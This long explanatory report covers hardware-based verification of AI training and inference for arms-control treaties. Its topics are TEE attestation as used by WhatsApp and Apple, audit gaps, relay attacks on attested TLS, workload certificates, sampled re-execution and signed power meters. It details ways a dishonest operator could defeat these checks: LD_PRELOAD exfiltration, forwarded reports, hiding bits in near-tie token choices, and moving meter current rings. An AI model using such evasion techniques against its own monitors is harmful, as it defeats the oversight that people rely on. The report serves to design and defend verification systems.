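The only overhead figures here come from the vendor, NVIDIA. It ran the large language model Qwen3.5-397B on a Blackwell server with confidential mode on and off. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) each, confidential mode cut throughput per GPU by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on how many requests ran at once. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss was 1.0 to 3.6 per cent. NVIDIA attributes much of the slowdown to securely submitting each piece of work to the GPU, so many small pieces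 cause more delay than a few large ones. At the worst of these rates, the 10,000 accelerators would lose the output of 750. The tests covered inference on software that NVIDIA had helped to tune for confidential mode, so they are a poor guide to how much it would slow training.

Google is preparing its own confidential accelerator. In November 2026, Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* reported on the TPU 8tx, which combines silicon from Google's 8t training chip with AMD CPUs. Google claims almost no performance penalty, according to Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, but Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* noted that the company had not given specifications, prices or shipping dates. Google's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists the system as "coming soon" and does not mention attestation, so it is unclear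 what a verifier could check.

### How a phone checks the WhatsApp service

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. But if a user wants a server to summarise unread messages, the server has to read them too, so the phone checks the server's software before it sends anything.

When Meta builds a new virtual-machine image, it sends the image's hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare adds the hash to a transparency log, a record that allows new entries but no changes or deletions, and returns a signature. Phones accept only images with this signature, so Meta cannot give one user a special version without leaving an entry in the log. Meta also promises to release the images to eligible researchers, usually within about 90 days if a security fix must stay secret at first.

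When the user asks for a summary, Meta describes roughly the following exchange.

1. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address. Meta's systems then pick a machine without knowing who the user is, so they cannot steer one person to a compromised machine.
2. The phone sends a nonce.
3. The virtual machine generates a new key pair. It collects the nonce, the log signatures and AMD's certificates in a bundle, and the CPU's security processor signs a report that includes hashes of the bundle and of the new public key.
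4. The phone checks that the nonce is its own, that the hashes match, and that the certificates lead to AMD's root key, which the app already contains. It also checks the firmware version, and whether the log signatures have expired or Meta has revoked any of the software.
5. The phone sends the messages over a connection that only the holder of the new private key could have set up.

The hash of the public key binds the report to this connection, so an operator cannot forward an honest machine's report while a different machine receives the messages.

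A company that owns a model can rely on the same kind of check when it sends the model to somebody else's data centre. NVIDIA describes a key broker, a service that releases the decryption key for the weights only after the virtual machine passes attestation, so until then the data centre's operator has only an encrypted file.

Gloria Z points out that an outside auditor could follow the same process as the user. The auditor would send its own nonce, check the same signatures and compare the image's hash with the hash of software it had reviewed, without seeing anyone's messages. WhatsApp users can already export the attestation report, certificates and log signatures for their own requests, and could give them to an outsider.

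The procedure would need some changes. A user needs any one trustworthy machine, but the verifier in the running example needs a response from all 10,000 accelerators. Anonymous routing would prevent the verifier from choosing which machine to query. The verifier would also review the software for different properties, such as whether it can run training or whether it refuses models that are not on the declared list, rather than whether it keeps messages private.

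### Getting from the hash to the source code

The review is easiest if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. This requires developers to keep every input the same, including the compiler and the libraries. Gloria Z notes that few projects manage it fully, because some steps depend on the machine compiling the code. A common substitute is for the verifier to trust a builder, such as GitHub Actions, to compile the code and sign a statement of which source it used.

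Researchers cannot rebuild Meta's binary images from public source code, even when they receive the images. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that this made it difficult for the public to verify the whole system. Researchers can still study the binaries, but this is much slower than reading source code. Meta also keeps the models and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private and logs only their hashes. A verifier could compare hashes to check that the model had not changed from one day to the next, but would need test results for a model with that hash to learn what it can do.

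Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* goes further in some respects. Apple is extending its private AI service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. It says it will publish every binary and give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service, which would be particularly useful to a verifier deciding which machines to check. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. But Apple keeps the sole right to approve the software, which a treaty partner would probably not accept.

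Cloud customers can buy parts of this arrangement. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced an open-source toolkit from Google for encrypting prompts to an attested server. Google also offers Intel's attestation service for one of its confidential computing products, so that customers do not have to rely on Google to check its own machines.

### What the launch measurement missed

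A verifier learns little from a launch measurement if the software later loads something that changes its behaviour. In WhatsApp's system, the measurement directly covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's launch options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and uses it to check that file system. The main file system contains a program that checks files loaded later, including containers (packaged applications), models and prompts, against the transparency log. One hash can therefore cover many gigabytes of files, provided that every check works and nothing is loaded without a check.

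Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for gaps before the launch. Six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code. They reported 28 issues, eight of high severity.

One serious gap involved environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded these settings from files after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program. The library could have copied every message to another server, and the attestation report would still have been valid. Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

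The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe the virtual machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to protected memory, and the operating system would have granted that access. Meta added a bootloader that checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement. In both cases, the fix was to measure the input or have measured software treat it as untrusted.

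The phone's checks on the report also had flaws. As on the H100, the key that signs the report depends on the firmware, and AMD's certificate for that key gives the true firmware versions. The WhatsApp app instead relied on the version number in the report, which an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have set to anything. The app now uses the certificate. It had also failed to require a nonce, so an attacker who once stole a virtual machine's connection keys could have reused them indefinitely with the old report.

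Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists all 28 findings, including two more that matter to an outside verifier. The virtual machines that ran the language model did not verify the GPU's attestation, so a phone could have accepted the service even though nothing had checked its GPUs. The phone also did not check that the CPU belonged to Meta. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, an attacker could have used any compromised SEV-SNP CPU to impersonate the service. Meta has since published a list of authorised machines in an external log.

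Trail of Bits reports that Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight of low or informational severity unresolved. According to Hess and colleagues, Meta fully resolved six of the eight high-severity issues and partly resolved the other two. The consultants did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. The security firm NCC Group (2025) separately assessed the same service and, heise online reports, found unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host could have extracted data.

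The audit is strong evidence that such gaps are easy to create by accident, since Meta designed the system to withstand its own engineers. A dishonest prover could leave one deliberately. A verifier would therefore have to review everything the software reads after launch, and repeat the review for each new version. Meta releases a new base image about once a week.

Even the hash of a model's weights can cover too little. Gloria Z warns that two different models could share a hash if the hashing scheme does not specify how the numbers fit together. Suppose the scheme hashes only the list 1, 2, 3, 4. If the software fills a two-by-two matrix row by row, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input (1, 0) gives (1, 3). If it fills the matrix column by column, the rows are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the same input gives (1, 2). Both models have the same hash, so the scheme needs to cover the shape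 and order of the weights as well as their values. If the software rounds the weights to save memory after hashing them, the hash also does not cover the numbers that the GPU uses.

Tinfoil, which offers private inference, includes a commitment to its configuration file in the launch measurement to cover some of the files loaded later. According to Gloria Z, a small start-up program enforces that configuration, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. This closes many of the gaps at start-up, but it would not help if an attacker later exploited a kernel flaw to change the running programs.

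### Valid reports about bad software

The attested code may itself be bad. NVIDIA lists flaws in the application among the risks that its confidential containers do not cover. A program that trains a forbidden model can also run in a TEE and produce a valid report. A prover that wrote the software may also have hidden a backdoor in it.

Approved software can also send data out of the TEE by design. When a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, the model writes a search query, and the software sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta discloses this, limits each query to 100 characters, shows users the exact query and lets them turn the feature off. But a verifier could not learn from an attestation report alone that the software can do this, because the measurement is just a hash.

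A trusted execution environment also relies on assumptions about its hardware and vendor. Meta states that collusion with its hardware vendors is outside its threat model, but a state checking a rival could hardly exclude that possibility. The table lists what a verifier can conclude from a valid report if the hardware and the vendor are honest, and what remains open.

| Question | What a valid TEE report establishes | What remains open |
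|---|---|---|
| Is the hardware genuine? | A key that the vendor certified signed the report | Whether somebody has extracted the key, or the vendor has certified a false one |
| Which software started? | The hash of the software measured at launch | What the software does, and whether it contains a flaw or a backdoor |
| Which files and settings did it load later? | Only those that measured software checks or records | Any input that escapes the checks |
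| Which model did it load? | The hash of the weights, if measured software computes it correctly | What the model can do |
| Could the operator read or alter the job? | The processor's protections were on | Physical and side-channel attacks, and flaws in the software inside |
| Is the report current? | The device signed it after receiving the nonce | Whether an attacker has changed the running software since launch |
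| Was this all the work on the server? | Nothing | Whether a second virtual machine ran an undeclared job |

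## How is evidence tied to one particular run?

A valid report from accelerator 4,217 contains nothing about any model, so a prover could present it with a model trained on other machines. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a technical post from Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, describes the same gap in a commercial setting. The company's attestation covers what a server loads at launch, so two applications that start later on the same server have identical attestations even though they run different code.

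To close the gap, designers use a free field in the report. Software inside the TEE can write a short piece of data to this field, and the processor signs it together with the launch measurement. The field is too small for a model or a data set, but it can hold a hash.

### From the nonce to the signed output

The link between the report and a job takes six steps.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, *n*.
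2. The measured software in the confidential virtual machine generates a new key pair for this job, the session key. It keeps the private half, *sk*, in protected memory.
3. The software puts a hash of the nonce and the public half, *pk*, in the free field and requests a report.
4. The verifier checks the report. From then on, it attributes anything signed with *sk* to the software whose measurement it has approved.
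5. The software hashes the code, the data and the starting weights before the job uses them. During training it hashes the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints), and at the end it hashes the outputs.
6. The software signs the list of hashes with *sk*. The signed list is a workload certificate.

In symbols, with *A* for the processor's attestation key, *m* for the launch measurement and *W*₀, *W*₁, … for the successive weights:

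report = Sign_A(*m*, H(*n* ‖ *pk*))

certificate = Sign_sk(*n*, H(code), H(data), H(*W*₀), H(*W*₁), …, H(output))

Without the nonce, the prover could reuse last month's report. Without the hash of the public key *pk*, it could attach an honest machine's report to a certificate it had signed on a laptop. If the software signed only the outputs, the prover could decide later which code and data to name as their source.

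The practice of putting a key's hash in the report predates its use for AI. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) adapted the method to Intel's SGX and describes an earlier protocol that put a fingerprint of a temporary connection key in a TPM's attestation.

The GPU does not measure the job, so it contributes little to tying the evidence to a particular run. Software on the CPU has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU, then fetch them back at each checkpoint and hash them again. It should also check the GPU's own report and include it in the certificate.

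### Reports from the wrong machine

The prover controls the network between the verifier and the chips, so it could attempt a relay attack. When the verifier contacts machine A, which runs altered software, A could forward the nonce to machine B, which runs the approved software, and return B's report as its own. The defence is channel binding, which *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) describes as ensuring that the party on the connection is the one that underwent attestation. In the WhatsApp service, the hash of the server's public key in the report provides this binding.

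That defence fails if the honest machine's private key leaks. Many services send their attestation reports over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on encryption keys, and in some systems the server also sends its attestation report during the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying the report to such a connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The seven methods put a nonce, the server's public key, an early value from the handshake, or some combination of these in the report. None of them stopped an adversary who had obtained the server's temporary private key from mounting a relay attack, in which a client could accept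 a report from one machine and then send its data to another. The security conference ESORICS 2026 has accepted the underlying paper.

Van Lare's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) attributes the flaw to timing. The server produces the report before the key that will encrypt the data exists, so the report cannot include anything derived from that key.

WhatsApp combines a nonce with the server's public key, which is one of the seven methods. As of September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's system as vulnerable, so the phone's check ties the report to the connection only while the server's temporary key remains secret.

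Researchers disagree about how easily that key could leak. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of the public record for the flaw in one affected product, gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 but rates the attack as complex. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, a leak would require a physical attack. It also distinguishes weak designs that bind only a nonce from robust ones that bind data such as the server's certificate. Sardar and colleagues argue that the weakness matters even without physical access. Software inside the virtual machine usually generates the temporary key, so poor random numbers could make it predictable. They point to a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Even if a leak did require a physical attack, that would give a treaty verifier little reassurance, because the prover owns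 the building where the hardware is kept.

As a fix, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. By then both ends share a secret, and the server can put a value derived from it in the report. A relaying machine has separate connections to the verifier and the honest server, each with a different secret, so the honest server's report does not match the verifier's connection.

Several developers have accepted the finding. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists its own product among the vulnerable ones. A proposed internet standard that used the older method was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, and in September another vendor, Privasys, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, also accepts the flaw but stresses that the hardware and the reports remain sound. He recommends attesting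 each machine first, giving it a secret if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. This keeps out machines that never passed attestation, but it would help less against a prover who can extract keys from a machine that did pass, because the new secret would be in the same memory as the old key.

A related attack needs no forwarded report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the attested TLS protocols they studied did not verify the server's identity, so an attacker could redirect a connection to any server running the same software in a TEE. A single compromised TEE anywhere could endanger all the connections. In the running example, the prover could use a few well-maintained servers to answer queries meant for 1,250.

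The verifier therefore needs to know which machine answered as well as which software. For the GPUs, it can compare the device keys in the reports with those that inspectors recorded on delivery. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a check for programs that must be on the same machine. A TEE on the side that produces the evidence encrypts the nonce with a key specific to its machine. The program that asked for the evidence decrypts the nonce and compares it with the one it sent. If the prover relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

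The verifier will keep the certificate for years, so it needs more than a secure connection. If the prover copied the session key, it could sign false certificates even if the connection had worked properly. The measured software can reduce this risk by hashing the finished certificate and requesting a second report with that hash in the free field. The processor then signs the hash with its attestation key, which the virtual machine never holds. To get a false certificate signed this way, the prover would have to compromise the running software or the attestation key itself.

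### A certificate for a small training job

Suppose the prover adapts an approved model to medical questions. The job runs 1,000 training steps on eight accelerators over six hours and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The certificate might look like this, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Field | Value | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate number | 318 | Withholding certificate 317 without leaving a gap |
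| Nonce | 70 415 926 | Resubmitting the certificate of an earlier job |
| Chips | Identities of the CPU and of accelerators 4,217 to 4,224 | Attributing the job to other chips |
| Launch measurement | a07e | Using logging software that the verifier has not reviewed |
| Job type | Training | Relabelling the job as inference afterwards |
| Code and settings | 5d13 | Naming a different training program later |
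| Starting weights | c2f8 | Naming a different starting model later |
| Data | 81b6, the root of a Merkle tree over 1,000 batches in order | Adding, removing or reordering data in the record |
| Random seed | 2 718 | Blaming a failed re-execution on a different random draw |
| Checkpoints | Ten hashes, the last of which is e934 | Inventing a training history later, or presenting another model as the result |
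| Use | 48 accelerator-hours | Counting the same hours towards another job |

Each entry in the last column assumes that the measured software filled in the field correctly. The verifier can cross-check some fields. For example, if it sent the nonce at 09:00 and received the certificate at 15:05, eight accelerators can have worked on this job for a combined total of at most about 48.7 hours, whatever the server's clock showed.

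The job type is harder to check. In the design of Baker and colleagues, the prover declares whether a job is training or inference, and which parts of memory or which data packets hold the weights and the data. The system software then has to test these labels, which it can do by examining how data moves. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, which should involve the weights. The software can't assume that whatever enters the cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model, because a prover could disguise forbidden weights as an ordinary output file or generate training data inside the cluster.

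The software could run such tests on the cluster itself, or sign a log for the verifier to test later in a TEE or on a trusted cluster. Nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably when the prover deliberately obscures its code, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem.

The prover could also connect compliant chips to chips that log nothing, which could then exchange data or give instructions without a record. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip should require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them. Alternatively, the controlling CPU could list every chip in the certificate, which would expose any addition or omission.

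The certificate number helps only if the prover cannot reset it. Baker and colleagues propose that chips securely store a count of the certificates they have produced. The verifier requests the count with a new nonce, and if the signed answer is 318, it expects 318 certificates. They also consider chips that keep the certificates in ordinary memory and never lose power. To check that a chip has stayed on, the verifier would give it a password at start-up and request it later, since a loss of power would erase the password.

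Hashes can also link certificates. The final weights in certificate 318 have the hash e934. If a safety test and the inference servers both report a model with that hash, the verifier can trace an answer back to the training job. An inference certificate would need only a nonce, the hash of the weights, and hashes of the request and the answer. With a Merkle tree, one signature could cover a whole day's answers.

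### Who makes the record

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed an early way to connect chips to training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. The prover would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would later read the logs from a sample of chips. For each logged hash, the prover would have to identify the training run it came from and show that the run was as declared. Because the prover could not predict which chips inspectors would choose, using many chips for a forbidden run would risk discovery. The hashes would record the weights only at isolated moments, and chips would need the new firmware before the forbidden run began.

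Baker and colleagues keep the idea of a record on the chip, and acknowledge that two of their ways to detect missing certificates resemble Shavit's proposals. But their certificates cover a whole job, including its code and data. They assume that both the AI chips and the CPUs have tamper-evident secure boot, which a verifier cannot assume of chips already in use.

Some companies, including EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, have tried to make training records with hardware that is already on sale, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). In the approach they describe, software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators produces the record, and a TEE supplies evidence of which software ran. Developers could deploy this quickly because no chip has to change, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it therefore relies on the limited security of existing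 devices.

Mithril's AICert uses a TPM instead. It ties the training configuration, the hashes of the data sets and the output weights to the measurements the TPM took at start-up, according to *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026). AICert supports fine-tuning in one predefined container and gives only a coarse view of what happens during the run. The paper also describes Atlas, which uses Intel TDX and writes each training and inference step to a transparency log.

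AIBoMGen is a prototype training service that produces an "AI bill of materials", a signed list of what went into a model. It does not use trusted hardware. Users upload a model, data and settings, but cannot run their own code. The service trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. A verifier can then upload a file and check whether its hash is in the record.

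Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the prototype on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. For the longest job, this was under 0.2 per cent of the total time. The trade-off is less flexibility, because the prototype accepts only classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow software framework.

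The prototype signs everything with a single key pair that the platform manages. That may be acceptable if an independent body runs the platform, and the paper suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could support it. If the prover ran the platform, the signatures would prove nothing to the verifier, because the prover could sign a record of a job that never happened. Anyone who broke out of the container or stole the key could do the same. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention storing the key in a hardware security module and later placing the training software in a TEE as possible improvements. They left TEEs out of the prototype because of their cost, their dependence on particular hardware and their history of side-channel flaws.

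Attestable audits, which Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed in 2025, apply the same kind of binding to tests of a finished model. The model's owner loads the model into a TEE and the auditor loads the benchmark, so neither has to reveal theirs to the other. The TEE runs the test, and the attestation ties the score to the model and the benchmark. The researchers' prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. The score applies to the deployed model only if the inference servers use weights with the same hash.

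| Design | What it records | Who vouches for the record | Main gap for an outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots | Occasional hashes of the weights in a chip's memory | The chip's firmware | Work between snapshots |
| Certificates of Baker and colleagues | Job type, code, data and models | System software on secured chips and CPUs | No reliable test yet for disguised code and data |
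| EQTY Lab's records | How a developer trained a model | Software on the CPU, attested by a TEE | Limited security of existing devices |
| AICert | Configuration, data hashes and output weights | A TPM | Little view of the job while it runs |
| Attestable audits | Model, benchmark and score | A TEE | How the model came about |
| AIBoMGen | Inputs, settings, environment and outputs | The platform's single key | Whoever holds the key can sign anything |

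### Running samples again

A verifier that doubts the prover's hardware can check a certificate's claims by rerunning the computation. For the medical model, it would load checkpoint 4, the declared code and batches 401 to 500 onto a trusted cluster, which would first check the files' hashes against the certificate. The cluster would then run 100 steps and compare the result with checkpoint 5. The prover would have to disclose the files to the cluster, but not to the verifier's staff.

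Repeating everything would double the cost, so the verifier takes a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier picks *k* segments at random. Each pick misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* picks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For the same chance, the verifier needs 29 checks if a tenth of the segments are false and 2,995 if one in a thousand is. The chance does not depend on the total number of segments, so with a million segments, 300 checks would repeat only 0.03 per cent of the work.

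The prover must commit to all the checkpoints before it learns which segments the verifier has chosen. Otherwise it could compute only those segments honestly. The Merkle root and the signed checkpoint hashes serve as this commitment.

Sampling is much less effective against a lie confined to one segment. Suppose the prover trains honestly for 500 steps, replaces the weights with those of a forbidden model, and continues honestly from there. Nine of the ten segments pass, and three random checks find the bad one only 30 per cent of the time. In a job with 10,000 segments, 300 checks would find it about 3 per cent of the time. The verifier can improve these odds by measuring how much the weights change between neighbouring checkpoints and always re-running the segments with the largest changes. The prover could then spread the change over many segments, but that would increase *f* and make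 random checks more effective.

Even a perfect match leaves some doubt about how the prover produced the model. Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties of a declaration, taken from earlier work on proving what data a model was trained on. A declaration is faithful if running the declared job gives the declared result, and unique if nobody could practically have produced a faithful declaration without doing that job. Re-execution tests only faithfulness, so a prover might design strange code or data that reproduces a model it had obtained in another way. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues would restrict what code and data may look like, though they say it is unclear which restrictions would suffice. Knowing how much computing power the prover had also helps the verifier, since inventing a convincing false history may take more than the prover could spare.

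Software methods such as proof-of-learning and zero-knowledge proofs aim to provide similar evidence without a trusted chip in the prover's building. A signed certificate connects the files to particular chips, and re-execution tests whether the files are consistent, so the two support each other.

### When honest runs disagree

An honest repetition can give different numbers, which complicates the comparison. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

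A GPU splits large sums among thousands of small units. The order of the additions affects rounding, and it can depend on the chip model, the math library version, and how many requests the chip handles at once. An honest re-execution on different hardware may therefore produce weights with a completely different hash, so the verifier has to compare the weights themselves and accept small differences, up to some tolerance. It should also rerun short segments of training from the prover's own checkpoints, because rounding differences tend to grow as training continues.

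At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be quite different. So the verifier can feed the declared answer back into the model and check whether an honest run could have picked each token, but it should not generate a new answer and compare the texts.

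A dishonest prover can exploit any tolerance the verifier allows. If one token in 100 is a near-tie, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about ten of them. With two acceptable choices each time, 2¹⁰ or 1,024 versions of the answer would pass, and the prover could hide ten bits of information in its choice of version. It might also run the model with numbers rounded more coarsely and use the time saved for undeclared work.

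In training, small deviations can add up. Suppose the verifier accepts a difference of *d* in each of 1,000 segments. Rounding errors of that size in random directions would add up to about √1,000 × *d*, or 32*d*. A prover who pushed the weights in the same direction every time could move them by 1,000*d*, and every segment would still pass. To detect this, the verifier would have to compare the differences across its samples and look for a common direction.

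The tolerance also changes the sampling formula. If a check recognises a false segment with probability *s*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*k*. With *s* = 50%, *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, that chance is about 78% instead of 95%.

A tighter tolerance raises *s* but produces more false alarms. If an honest segment fails one time in 100, then 300 checks of an honest job have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The verifier could repeat each failed segment on a second machine before it accuses anyone, or compare the job's total failures with the number expected from honest work.

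A better approach is to make honest runs agree more closely. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation in inference among the practical problems that a verification scheme has to solve. The prover could fix the order of operations, though this would slow the computation somewhat, and the certificate could record the chip model, the library version and the number of requests processed together. The trusted cluster would then need some chips of every type that the prover uses.

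## When can a signed meter reading be believed?

A workload certificate describes only the job that the prover declared. A power meter on the prover's supply also registers undeclared work, and it does not rely on the software on the chips. The prover therefore has a strong reason to make the meter read low, and can do so in several easy ways that leave the meter's signature valid.

### From the cable to the signature

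Suppose 50 of the prover's servers, with 400 accelerators between them, form a row that draws 412 kW through a three-phase cable at 400 volts. Each phase carries about 600 amperes. A current transformer, a ring around the conductor, delivers a thousandth of that current to the meter. A converter turns this small current and the voltage into numbers thousands of times a second. The meter's processor multiplies current by voltage and averages the results over a minute to get 412 kW. The meter then signs the reading and sends it to the verifier.

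| Stage | How the operator could falsify the result |
|---|---|
| Physical quantity: current flows to the servers | Feed some servers through another cable |
| Probe: the ring delivers a thousandth of the current | Move the ring |
| Converter: samples become numbers | Supply a weakened or recorded signal |
| Processor: numbers become kilowatts | Change the scale factor or the firmware |
| Signing key: the meter signs the reading | Copy the key and sign invented readings |
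| Transmission: the record travels to the verifier | Alter, delay or delete the record |

The signature reveals only alterations made in transmission. Designers therefore sign as close to the sensor as they can and put everything from the converter onwards in one sealed case. The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that looks for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, follows this principle. Kromer, Harris and Townsend summarise its rules in *Seismic Data Acquisition System (SDAS) Component Evaluation*. Each station must digitise and sign its data at the sensor site, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The signing device must generate its own private key and never disclose it. Commands sent to the station must also be signed, because an attacker who could change its settings could falsify readings without forging a signature.

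Kromer and colleagues at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, tested equipment for such stations in May and June 2002. The signatures were valid, and the signing unit detected when someone opened its case. But the team could not yet test the alarm on the surrounding vault, had not evaluated the signatures on commands, and had not confirmed that the unit used its certified signing card securely. Anyone with the public key can check a signature remotely, but testing the vault alarm requires a visit to the station.

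Sensors outside the treaty network may have less protection. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reported that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors.

### One signed record

A record from the row meter might contain the following fields.

| Field | Value | Fraud it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Meter 31 | Presenting a quiet row's readings as those of a busy row |
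| Sequence number | 88,214 | Deleting a record without leaving a gap |
| Time | 3 March, 14:00 to 14:01 UTC | Resubmitting an old reading for a new period |
| Value | Average 412 kW; running total 1,204,300 kWh | Hiding the energy used while records are missing |
| Calibration reference | Certificate C-77, ratio 1,000 to 1 | Claiming later that a different scale factor applied |
| Status | Case closed, clock synchronised | Concealing an alarm that the meter detected |
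| Signature | 9c41… | Changing any field, or inventing a record without the key |

In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia researcher who worked on treaty monitoring for many years, includes repetition and delay, as well as false origin and alteration, among the things such a record has to rule out. Delay matters because the prover could hold back a genuine record for a week while deciding whether to submit it or report a broken meter, so the verifier needs a deadline. The test-ban network allows its seismic stations a transmission delay of less than five minutes.

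Electric car drivers in Germany can already check records much like this one. German weights-and-measures law requires approved meters for billing and gives customers a way to check the measured values. Many charging points sign the meter's readings at the start and end of a session. In the Open Charge Metering Format, a common layout for these records, the signed text can include the meter's serial number, a running number, the energy total and the time. It also records whether the clock was synchronised or the time is only informative. The customer loads the record and the charging point's public key into free software, which checks the signature.

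The driver has some advantages over a treaty verifier. The driver can read the meter's display on the spot and compare the total with the car's battery gauge. The driver also has less reason to fear a cable that bypasses the meter, because a charging company that wants to overcharge needs a high reading and the cable would lose the company money. A data-centre operator with something to hide wants a low reading, which a bypass cable provides.

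### False readings with valid signatures

A bypass cable leaves no trace in the meter, so an inspector has to check the wiring or compare the meter with instruments elsewhere in the building.

A wrongly calibrated meter also produces records that look valid. If an installer sets the ratio to 800 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, the meter reports 330 kW instead of 412. The calibration field records the wrong ratio but does not correct it. The test-ban network checks for such errors before it accepts a station. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, describe how Sandia's engineers compare a station's sensor with a calibrated one beside it, feed the converter a standard voltage, and test its timing with a signal generator synchronised to GPS. During a site visit, they compare the circuit drawings with the wiring. Some stations must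 then run for at least three months before certification.

An inspector could test the row meter in a similar way, by closing a calibrated ring around the same conductors while the load changes. The inspector would have to return unannounced, because a prover could restore the true ratio for an expected visit.

The prover could also move the probe after calibration. Heavy circuits often divide each phase between two parallel cables. If the prover moves the rings from around both cables to around only one, the reading falls to about 206 kW. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* (2010), written for seismic station equipment, lists status flags for an open housing, an open digitiser, an open vault door, a broken seal and moved equipment. These flags are configurable, so one that always shows "no" is useful only if an inspector has connected and tested its switch.

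Analysts for the test-ban network also watch for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network (Sandia National Laboratories, 2014). A large earthquake should appear at many stations, so it would be missing from the data of a station that replayed last month's recording. A similar but weaker check is possible with power meters, because a dip in the grid voltage should appear on every meter connected to the same supply. This would make a replayed voltage signal easier to detect, but it would not reveal that somebody had moved a current ring.

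A meter calculates energy by multiplying power by time, so if the prover slows the meter's clock by 10 per cent, the meter can report the right power in every record and still undercount the month's energy by a tenth. For a row drawing a constant 412 kW, nearly 30,000 kWh would go unrecorded over 30 days. Guralp Systems' equipment sets a flag when its clock differs by 1,000 microseconds or more, and sets other flags when the GPS receiver is off or the clock is not locked to its signal. GPS alone is poor protection because the prover controls the area around the antenna and could transmit a false signal. The verifier can limit the error by sending the meter nonces and timing the replies on its own clock, as it would for a workload certificate.

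Records can also go missing. If only the connection fails, the meter can store its records and send them later. Draelos advised in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* that test-ban stations keep a short-term archive, and Herrington and colleagues tested whether stations resent their data after an outage. Guralp Systems' sender software checks its transmission log for gaps and handles requests to resend.

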